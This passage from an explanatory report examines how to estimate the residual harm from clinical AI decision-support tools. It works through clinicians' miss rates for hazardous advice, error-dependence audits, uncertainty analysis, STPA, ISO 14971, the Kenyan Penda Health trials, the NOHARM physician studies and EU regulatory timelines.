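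This test is very hard to pass. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000, because the whole confidence interval has to lie below the limit. With 1,000 cases, that happens only if there are no more than two shared errors, but about seven are expected under independence. Nearly all the other audits would be inconclusive. With 20,000 cases, about 142 shared errors are expected, and the pair passes with up to about 145.

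Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases. Many good models would also fail a perfectly precise test, because some cases are hard for everyone. In Zöller and colleagues' study, the ratio was at least 1.3 for every pairing.

The ratio of the observed rate of shared errors to the rate expected if errors were independent is also a poor guide to how many errors there are. If a clinician and a model are each wrong in 2% of cases and both are wrong in 0.08%, the ratio is 2 and the pair fails the ratio test. If each is wrong in 20% of cases and both are wrong in 4.4%, the ratio is 1.1 and the pair passes, with 55 times as many shared errors. To guard against this, Amoei and colleagues also require the model to be accurate enough, and they call for a separate, tighter limit for cases that could lead to serious harm. If such cases make up 1% of the total, an audit of 1,000 cases will contain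 only about ten of them.

In the audit, clinicians and the model read the cases separately, so its 1.5% is a double-fault rate, not a residual rate. The model was wrong in 75 cases, and unaided clinicians were right in 60 of them. If seeing the model's answer led clinicians to accept its error in 15 of those 60, and they also accepted it in the 15 they got wrong unaided, the residual rate would be 3%. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model. They also want the four counts updated after adoption, because a new version can make fewer errors overall but more in the cases clinicians get wrong. As far as they know, no one has published a table of these counts for a hospital's own cases.

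### Carrying uncertainty through the product

All the inputs are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the residual rate. The 92% success rate in the sepsis simulation has a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 98%, so the miss rate could be anything from 2% to 14%:

```
1.92% ×  2% = 0.04%
1.92% × 14% = 0.27%
```

The upper figure is seven times the lower one, even though the hazardous-advice rate is treated as exact. The interval is also symmetrical around 92%, which doesn't suit a count as low as six misses. Wilson's formula, which works better for small counts, gives a miss rate of about 4% to 16% and a residual rate of 0.07% to 0.31%.

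The hazardous-advice rate comes from nearly a million data points, so chance adds little uncertainty to it. The main uncertainty is whether it holds for new patients. If the analyst thinks the true rate could plausibly be half or double the estimate, multiplying the lowest hazardous-advice rate by the lowest miss rate, and the highest by the highest, gives a range of about 0.03% to 0.6%. This range is too wide, because the two rates are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction.

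Simulation can account for uncertainty in the inputs. The analyst describes each input by a distribution of plausible values, and a computer draws one value from each, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the products is the range for the residual rate, here roughly 0.05% to 0.4%. Swain and Guttmann describe an early use of the method in the reactor safety study WASH-1400. Its analysts generally set the range for each human error rate by dividing and multiplying the central estimate by three or ten.

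The degree of dependence can also have a distribution. If *a* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and the other inputs stay at 1.92% and 8%, the residual rate ranges from 0.18% to 1.0%. Not knowing the degree of dependence therefore creates more uncertainty than the small number of trials does, and testing more doctors on the same planted errors would not reduce it.

### Repeated trials by the same clinician

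Confidence intervals usually assume that every trial is separate. The 76 hazardous trials came from 38 doctors with two each, and a doctor who misses one error may be more likely to miss another. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

**1 + (trials per clinician − 1) × ρ**

where ρ measures how alike one clinician's trials are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1.2 and the 76 trials are worth about 63. The effect is much larger in experiments with many trials per person. With 20 clinicians and 50 trials each, 1,000 trials would be worth only 93.

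The simulation also used just six patients, so each hazardous recommendation appeared in about 13 trials. With the same ρ of 0.2 for trials that share a patient, the 76 trials carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. Recruiting more doctors would barely improve the estimate, because they would all see the same six recommendations. Adding more patients and more kinds of error would help more.

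An analyst with the full data can avoid guessing ρ by resampling. The analyst repeatedly draws clinicians at random, keeping all of each clinician's trials together, recalculates the miss rate each time, and uses the spread of the results as the interval.

### What zero failures can show

When clinicians catch every error in a trial, their true miss rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with the result, about 3/*n*. If the doctors had caught all 76 pieces of hazardous advice, their miss rate could still have been as high as 3.9%.

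Showing that clinicians' miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 pieces of hazardous advice with no misses. In everyday use, the sepsis tool would need more than 15,000 decisions to produce that many.

The same rule applies directly to the residual rate. If reviewers examine 2,000 separate decisions and find no accepted hazardous advice, the residual rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. Such a result would support the published estimate without multiplying rates or assuming independence. But the true rate has to be well below 0.15% for this result to be likely. The chance of finding no accepted hazardous advice is only 5% at a true rate of 0.15%, and 82% at 0.01%.

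### The objection from system safety

Some safety engineers think that multiplying failure rates doesn't capture how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed an approach based on systems theory, in which accidents come from inadequate control over how people, software and organisations interact. They can happen even when every component works as intended. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Leveson co-wrote, applies this approach to decision-support software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

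System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses to prevent. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive, and looks for actions that could be unsafe. An action can be unsafe if it is missing, is taken when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, lasts too long, or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen.

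The event tree for a residual rate has no branch for timing. If a tool correctly advises against a drug and the doctor agrees, but the nurse has already given it, the case still falls on a success branch.

The tree also omits most of what Thomas and colleagues found at Veterans Affairs. Three or four people managed thousands of software rules. Some rules were several versions behind the supplier's latest release, and nobody was responsible for checking whether rules still worked. The team learned about broken rules mainly from voluntary reports and received no feedback from investigations of patient harm. Under these conditions, a hazardous-advice rate could go out of date without anyone noticing.

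Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) similarly argue in *From Silos to Systems* that existing methods for examining AI look at components or interactions, such as a person's reliance on an AI assistant, one at a time, without connecting them. One of their three case studies is a tool under development in the Netherlands that warns clinicians of sepsis in premature babies. They found that STPA works for AI systems with some changes, and that it can reveal hazards that build up from several separate problems.

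The usual reply is that a hospital has to choose between designs, and a list of unsafe actions doesn't show which design is safer. Swain and Guttmann claim only that their own figures are adequate for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants.

The objection is a good reason to look for missing branches before multiplying, which STPA is well suited to, but a weaker reason not to multiply at all, because inaccurate absolute figures can still support a sound comparison. Suppose a hospital can afford either an update that halves the sepsis tool's hazardous advice or a second clinician's check. If the first clinician's miss rate doesn't change, the update lowers the residual rate from 0.15% to 0.08%. The second check lowers it to 0.03% at moderate dependence but to 0.083% at high dependence, which is slightly worse than the update.

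The second check is therefore better if the second clinician catches more than half of what the first misses. The 1.92% and the first clinician's 8% cancel out of this comparison, so the hospital can choose even if both figures are badly wrong. The hospital might still find through STPA that no second clinician is on duty at night.

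## From accepted errors to patient harm, compared with care without AI

Many of the decisions counted in the residual rate harm no one. A pharmacist may query a dose, a nurse may notice the patient's blood pressure rising and reduce the drug, or the patient may tolerate the mistake. Agweyu and colleagues found no resulting harm in the 67 Kenyan encounters where clinicians adopted harmful advice, but with so few cases the true chance of harm could still be as high as 4.4%.

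### The two probabilities in ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It splits the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation occurs, meaning that someone is exposed to a hazard, and P2 is the chance that the situation leads to harm.

**chance of harm = P1 × P2**

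If the analyst treats accepted hazardous advice as the hazardous situation, P1 is the residual rate and P2 covers the last split of the event tree. The analyst could instead define the hazardous situation as the patient receiving the wrong dose. A pharmacist who stops the order then lowers P1 instead of P2. Either definition works if the analyst counts the pharmacist's effect only once.

P2 depends on the severity of the harm, so each severity level needs its own estimate. The table starts from the sepsis tool's published residual rate of 0.15%, or 150 accepted hazardous recommendations per 100,000 decisions. The P2 values are invented because nobody has measured them for this tool.

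| Severity | P2 | Expected harms per 100,000 decisions | Weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Moderate | 4% | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Severe | 1% | 1.5 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 15% | 22.5 | | 99 |

The weights come from the NOHARM benchmark. Wu and colleagues chose them because these weights kept the ranking of AI models stable, so they don't measure how much worse a severe injury is for a patient. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, severe harm would make up two-thirds of the total instead of about a third. A weighted total also equates four severe injuries with 96 mild ones, which is a good reason to publish the separate rows too.

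P2 has to describe the errors that clinicians accept, which may differ from the errors that the tool makes. Suppose a tool recommends 20 gross overdoses, which would harm half the patients who received them, and makes 80 small dosing errors, which would harm 5%. Across all 100 errors, P2 is 14%. If clinicians accept one of the overdoses and 20 of the small errors, P2 among those 21 is only about 7%, and an analyst who used 14% would roughly double the estimate of harm. The analyst could also underestimate harm, if clinicians are more likely to accept errors in very sick patients, who are least able to tolerate them.

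### Judging harm patient by patient

Experts can estimate P2 by reviewing a tool's errors one patient at a time. Schinkel, Reijers and van der Zaag (2026) describe a protocol for doing this before a hospital adopts a tool. Their tool predicts the result of a blood culture, a laboratory test for bacteria in the blood, so that emergency doctors can skip the test when a positive result is unlikely. The main danger is a false negative, where the tool predicts a negative result for a patient who has bacteria in the blood.

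The researchers run the tool on past patients who had the test. They select the positive cultures to which the tool gave a probability below 5%, then exclude contaminated samples and situations in which doctors would not have used the tool. Experts from several disciplines complete a questionnaire about each remaining patient's antibiotic treatment, diagnostic procedures and outcome, and then about overall harm and cost. The researchers measure how well the experts agree, and other experts settle the differences.

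Skipping the test might make no difference to a patient who was already taking the right antibiotic, but it could be disastrous for one whose doctors changed the drug because of the result. A false-negative rate counts these patients equally, whereas a reviewer with the full record can tell them apart. The reviewer still has to imagine what would have happened if the doctors had not had the result.

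The review also assumes that doctors would have followed the tool's advice. Estimating the expected harm in practice still requires a miss rate, which can't be calculated from these records because no doctor saw the advice.

The panel in the first Kenyan study rated the likelihood and severity of harm separately, as ISO 14971 requires. It found safety concerns in 547 of the notes that clinicians had written before consulting the tool. The panel thought harm was certain in only 42 of these (8%) and saw no likelihood of harm in 51. It rated the likelihood as low or moderate in the other 454. These verbal ratings are hard to convert into a P2.

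### From decisions to patients

The sepsis tool gives advice every four hours, so a patient goes through ten decisions in less than two days and 50 in just over eight. If decisions are independent, the chance that a patient's clinicians accept hazardous advice at least once in *n* decisions is

**1 − (1 − residual rate)^*n***

The published inputs give a residual rate of 0.154% before rounding:

```
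10 decisions:   1 − (1 − 0.00154)^10 = 1.5%
50 decisions:   1 − (1 − 0.00154)^50 = 7.4%
```

A tool with safe treatment in 99.8% of cases could therefore expose about one in 14 long-stay patients to a hazardous treatment.

Decisions about the same patient are rarely independent, though. If the record contains the wrong body weight, the tool will use it every time, and a doctor who has accepted the resulting advice once has little reason to reject it later. If accepted errors come in runs of five, their total number stays the same, but they affect about 1.5% of patients with 50 decisions instead of 7.4%.

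Each of those patients is exposed for 20 hours instead of four. Since about a fifth as many patients are affected, the number harmed rises only if a run of five errors is more than five times as likely to cause harm as a single error. That is plausible for some errors, because a patient may tolerate four hours of untreated low blood pressure but not 20. For those errors, a P2 estimated from single errors would be too low.

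### What the tool adds and what it prevents

A hospital also needs to know how much harm its patients would suffer without the tool. The difference has three parts:

**change in harm = harm added by accepted bad advice − harm that good advice could prevent + benefit lost when clinicians reject good advice**

A negative result means the tool makes care safer. The residual rate affects only the first part, so a tool with a very low rate isn't necessarily safer than no tool. The table compares two invented tools over 100,000 decisions, assuming for simplicity that all errors are equally harmful.

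| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors added by accepted bad advice | 50 | 500 |
| Errors that good advice could prevent | 100 | 2,000 |
| Of those, errors still made because clinicians reject the advice | 70 | 800 |
| Change in errors | +20 | −700 |

Clinicians accept ten times as many added errors from Tool B as from Tool A, yet Tool B makes care safer and Tool A makes it slightly more dangerous. Tool A produces little useful output, and clinicians reject most of what is useful.

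The harm added is usually smaller than the residual harm, because some clinicians would have made the same mistake on their own. In the prescribing experiment, the harm added by missing alerts corresponds to the 29-point loss of accuracy, not the 78% miss rate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that correct advice can also make care worse if it leads to more referrals than specialists can handle and patients wait longer. None of the three parts includes this harm.

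The sepsis tool's figures probably don't allow this comparison, because the rates with and without the tool describe different errors in different patients. In the hospital records, clinicians without the tool made a hazardous choice at about 14% of risky data points. In the safety calculation, clinicians given hazardous advice accept it only 8% of the time. If the two rates were comparable, clinicians would be safer with hazardous advice than with none.

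The first Kenyan study has counts for all three parts. Clinicians adopted harmful advice in 67 encounters, reduced or removed a risk after consulting the tool in 118, and kept to a harmful plan despite helpful advice in 362. On these counts, the encounters the tool made safer outnumbered those it made dangerous by 51. The difference would have been 413 if clinicians had also followed the helpful advice they ignored.

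That is encouraging but weak evidence of a benefit. In 51 of the 118 encounters, clinicians removed only part of the risk, and a trivial risk counts as much as a deadly one. The study had no control group, so some clinicians might have corrected themselves without the tool. Still, the clinicians' initial notes left a lot of risk to remove. The panel found a potentially severe or life-threatening risk in 137 of them (9%), more than the 115 encounters in which the tool gave harmful advice of any severity.

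### The Penda Health study

Researchers can avoid having to combine AI error rates with clinicians' miss rates by comparing clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which also hosted the other two Kenyan studies. Penda randomly chose about half the clinicians in each clinic to use a new version of its tool. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025.

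The new version checked the clinician's notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but could then leave their plan unchanged. The tool also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which group they came from. The table leaves out the first month, when clinicians were getting used to the tool.

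| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The last row implies that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. These totals reflect errors the tool introduced, errors it prevented and good advice clinicians ignored. They also reflect any tendency for the tool and clinicians to err on the same cases, or for clinicians to trust the tool too much, so the comparison doesn't need to assume that the tool's errors and clinicians' misses are independent.

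The result depends on the judgment of raters who saw only the notes. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Agreement between raters on whether a visit contained an error was only fair (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the type of error). Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, ran the study together, and OpenAI paid for it.

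Clinicians ignored many of the alerts at first. Between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, which could have been chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

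There is much less evidence about actual harm. Staff filed seven patient safety reports in the group with the tool and five in the group without it, or roughly 3.4 and 2.6 per 10,000 visits. One patient died in each group. Reviewers thought the tool's alerts might have prevented or reduced harm in three cases in each group, if clinicians had seen and followed them. One of these cases was the death of an infant with low oxygen levels. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but it's unclear whether the clinician saw the alert.

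Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool's advice did not actively cause harm in any of the reported cases, but this conclusion does not cover omissions. In three of the seven reports, the tool did not suggest a safer alternative. One of these involved a woman in early pregnancy who received a medicine that was unsafe for her. An analyst who counts omissions as hazardous advice would include these three cases.

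Follow-up calls found that 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered. What patients do after a visit can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

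### The later trial in the same clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that focused on patients' outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the AI tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

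Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result instead leaned towards the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08; below 1 favours the tool). The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which treated 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of the others. The tool's estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

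Notes and treatment plans were better with the tool, as in the earlier study, but the trial did not show better patient outcomes. One reason may be that clinicians still made poor use of the advice. Experts judged the clinician's response to a red alert unjustified in 716 of 1,000 encounters, although clinicians had at least partly followed the advice in 768. Clinicians who followed only part of the advice may often have left out something important.

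### Physicians working with AI on the NOHARM cases

Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 American generalist physicians, who each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The researchers scored each plan on how many of the appropriate actions it included and how many of its actions were appropriate, giving more weight to errors that could cause severe harm.

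Physicians scored higher with access to AI, in both the chat condition and the unrestricted one. Those who used it scored higher still, but they chose to use it and may have differed from the rest in other ways. As a group, physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested. If they had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

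That last result is the benefit lost when clinicians reject or overlook good advice. Doctors in the sepsis simulation also lost some of this benefit by stopping 29% of safe recommendations.

The benchmark also scores an empty plan, which represents doing nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the advice of any model tested. Wu and colleagues use this to argue that delay and inaction can cause harm, which is fair, since many patients wait a long time for a specialist. But a patient without AI normally has a doctor who acts, so the physicians using ordinary references represent care without AI much better than an empty plan does.

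The physicians worked with the model's real answers, so the scores reflect any tendency to miss the same things as the model. But no patient received the resulting treatment, and Wu and colleagues warn against interpreting the benchmark's harm rates as rates of real events.

### Why these studies can't detect rare severe harm

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

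**16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²**

where *p* is how common the outcome is. In the later Kenyan trial, 31 patients died or went to hospital, or 0.33% of those analysed. That gives:

```
a change of one fifth:               about 120,000 patients per group
1.5 extra cases per 100,000 patients: about 230 million per group
```

The increase of 1.5 cases matches the number of severe harms in the invented sepsis example. No trial could detect an increase that small. Randomising clinicians instead of patients requires even more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

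The trial's researchers similarly thought that detecting modest effects on rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. They caution that finding no difference in severe events does not show that the tool is as safe as care without it. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral on arrival, whom a bad recommendation could harm most.

Analysts can still estimate rare harm by multiplying measured rates, but they must then rely again on assumptions about dependence and P2. A trial can check part of this calculation. If the estimate is 20 extra treatment failures per 1,000 patients and the trial's upper limit is one per 1,000, some of the inputs must be wrong.

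### What the rules require

European Union medical device rules cover most software intended to guide treatment. They require the manufacturer to judge whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safety measures, is acceptable for each hazard and for the device as a whole. The manufacturer must also weigh the risks against the benefits. ISO 14971 describes how to do this but lets the manufacturer decide what counts as acceptable.

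Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer has to verify that its safety measures work. If it relies on clinicians to stop hazardous advice, their measured miss rate is the obvious evidence, though neither the standard nor the device rules set a maximum for it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. As adopted in 2024, the article doesn't specify what share of errors those people must catch. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain for healthcare managers in *The EU AI Act*. In a survey the paper cites, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

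A universal limit on error rates would be hard to set because, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue, an acceptable rate depends on the tool's purpose, patients' existing risk, the alternatives and the staff available. A limit on the miss rate alone could also encourage clinicians to reject good advice.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the deadline, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, changed the timetable. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the present dates are:

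| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Harmonised standards, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, could add more detailed requirements. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The division between the two sets of rules may also change. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

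Outside the EU, a tool may be subject to no device rules. For example, Kenya's regulator decided that the tool in the later trial was outside its remit.
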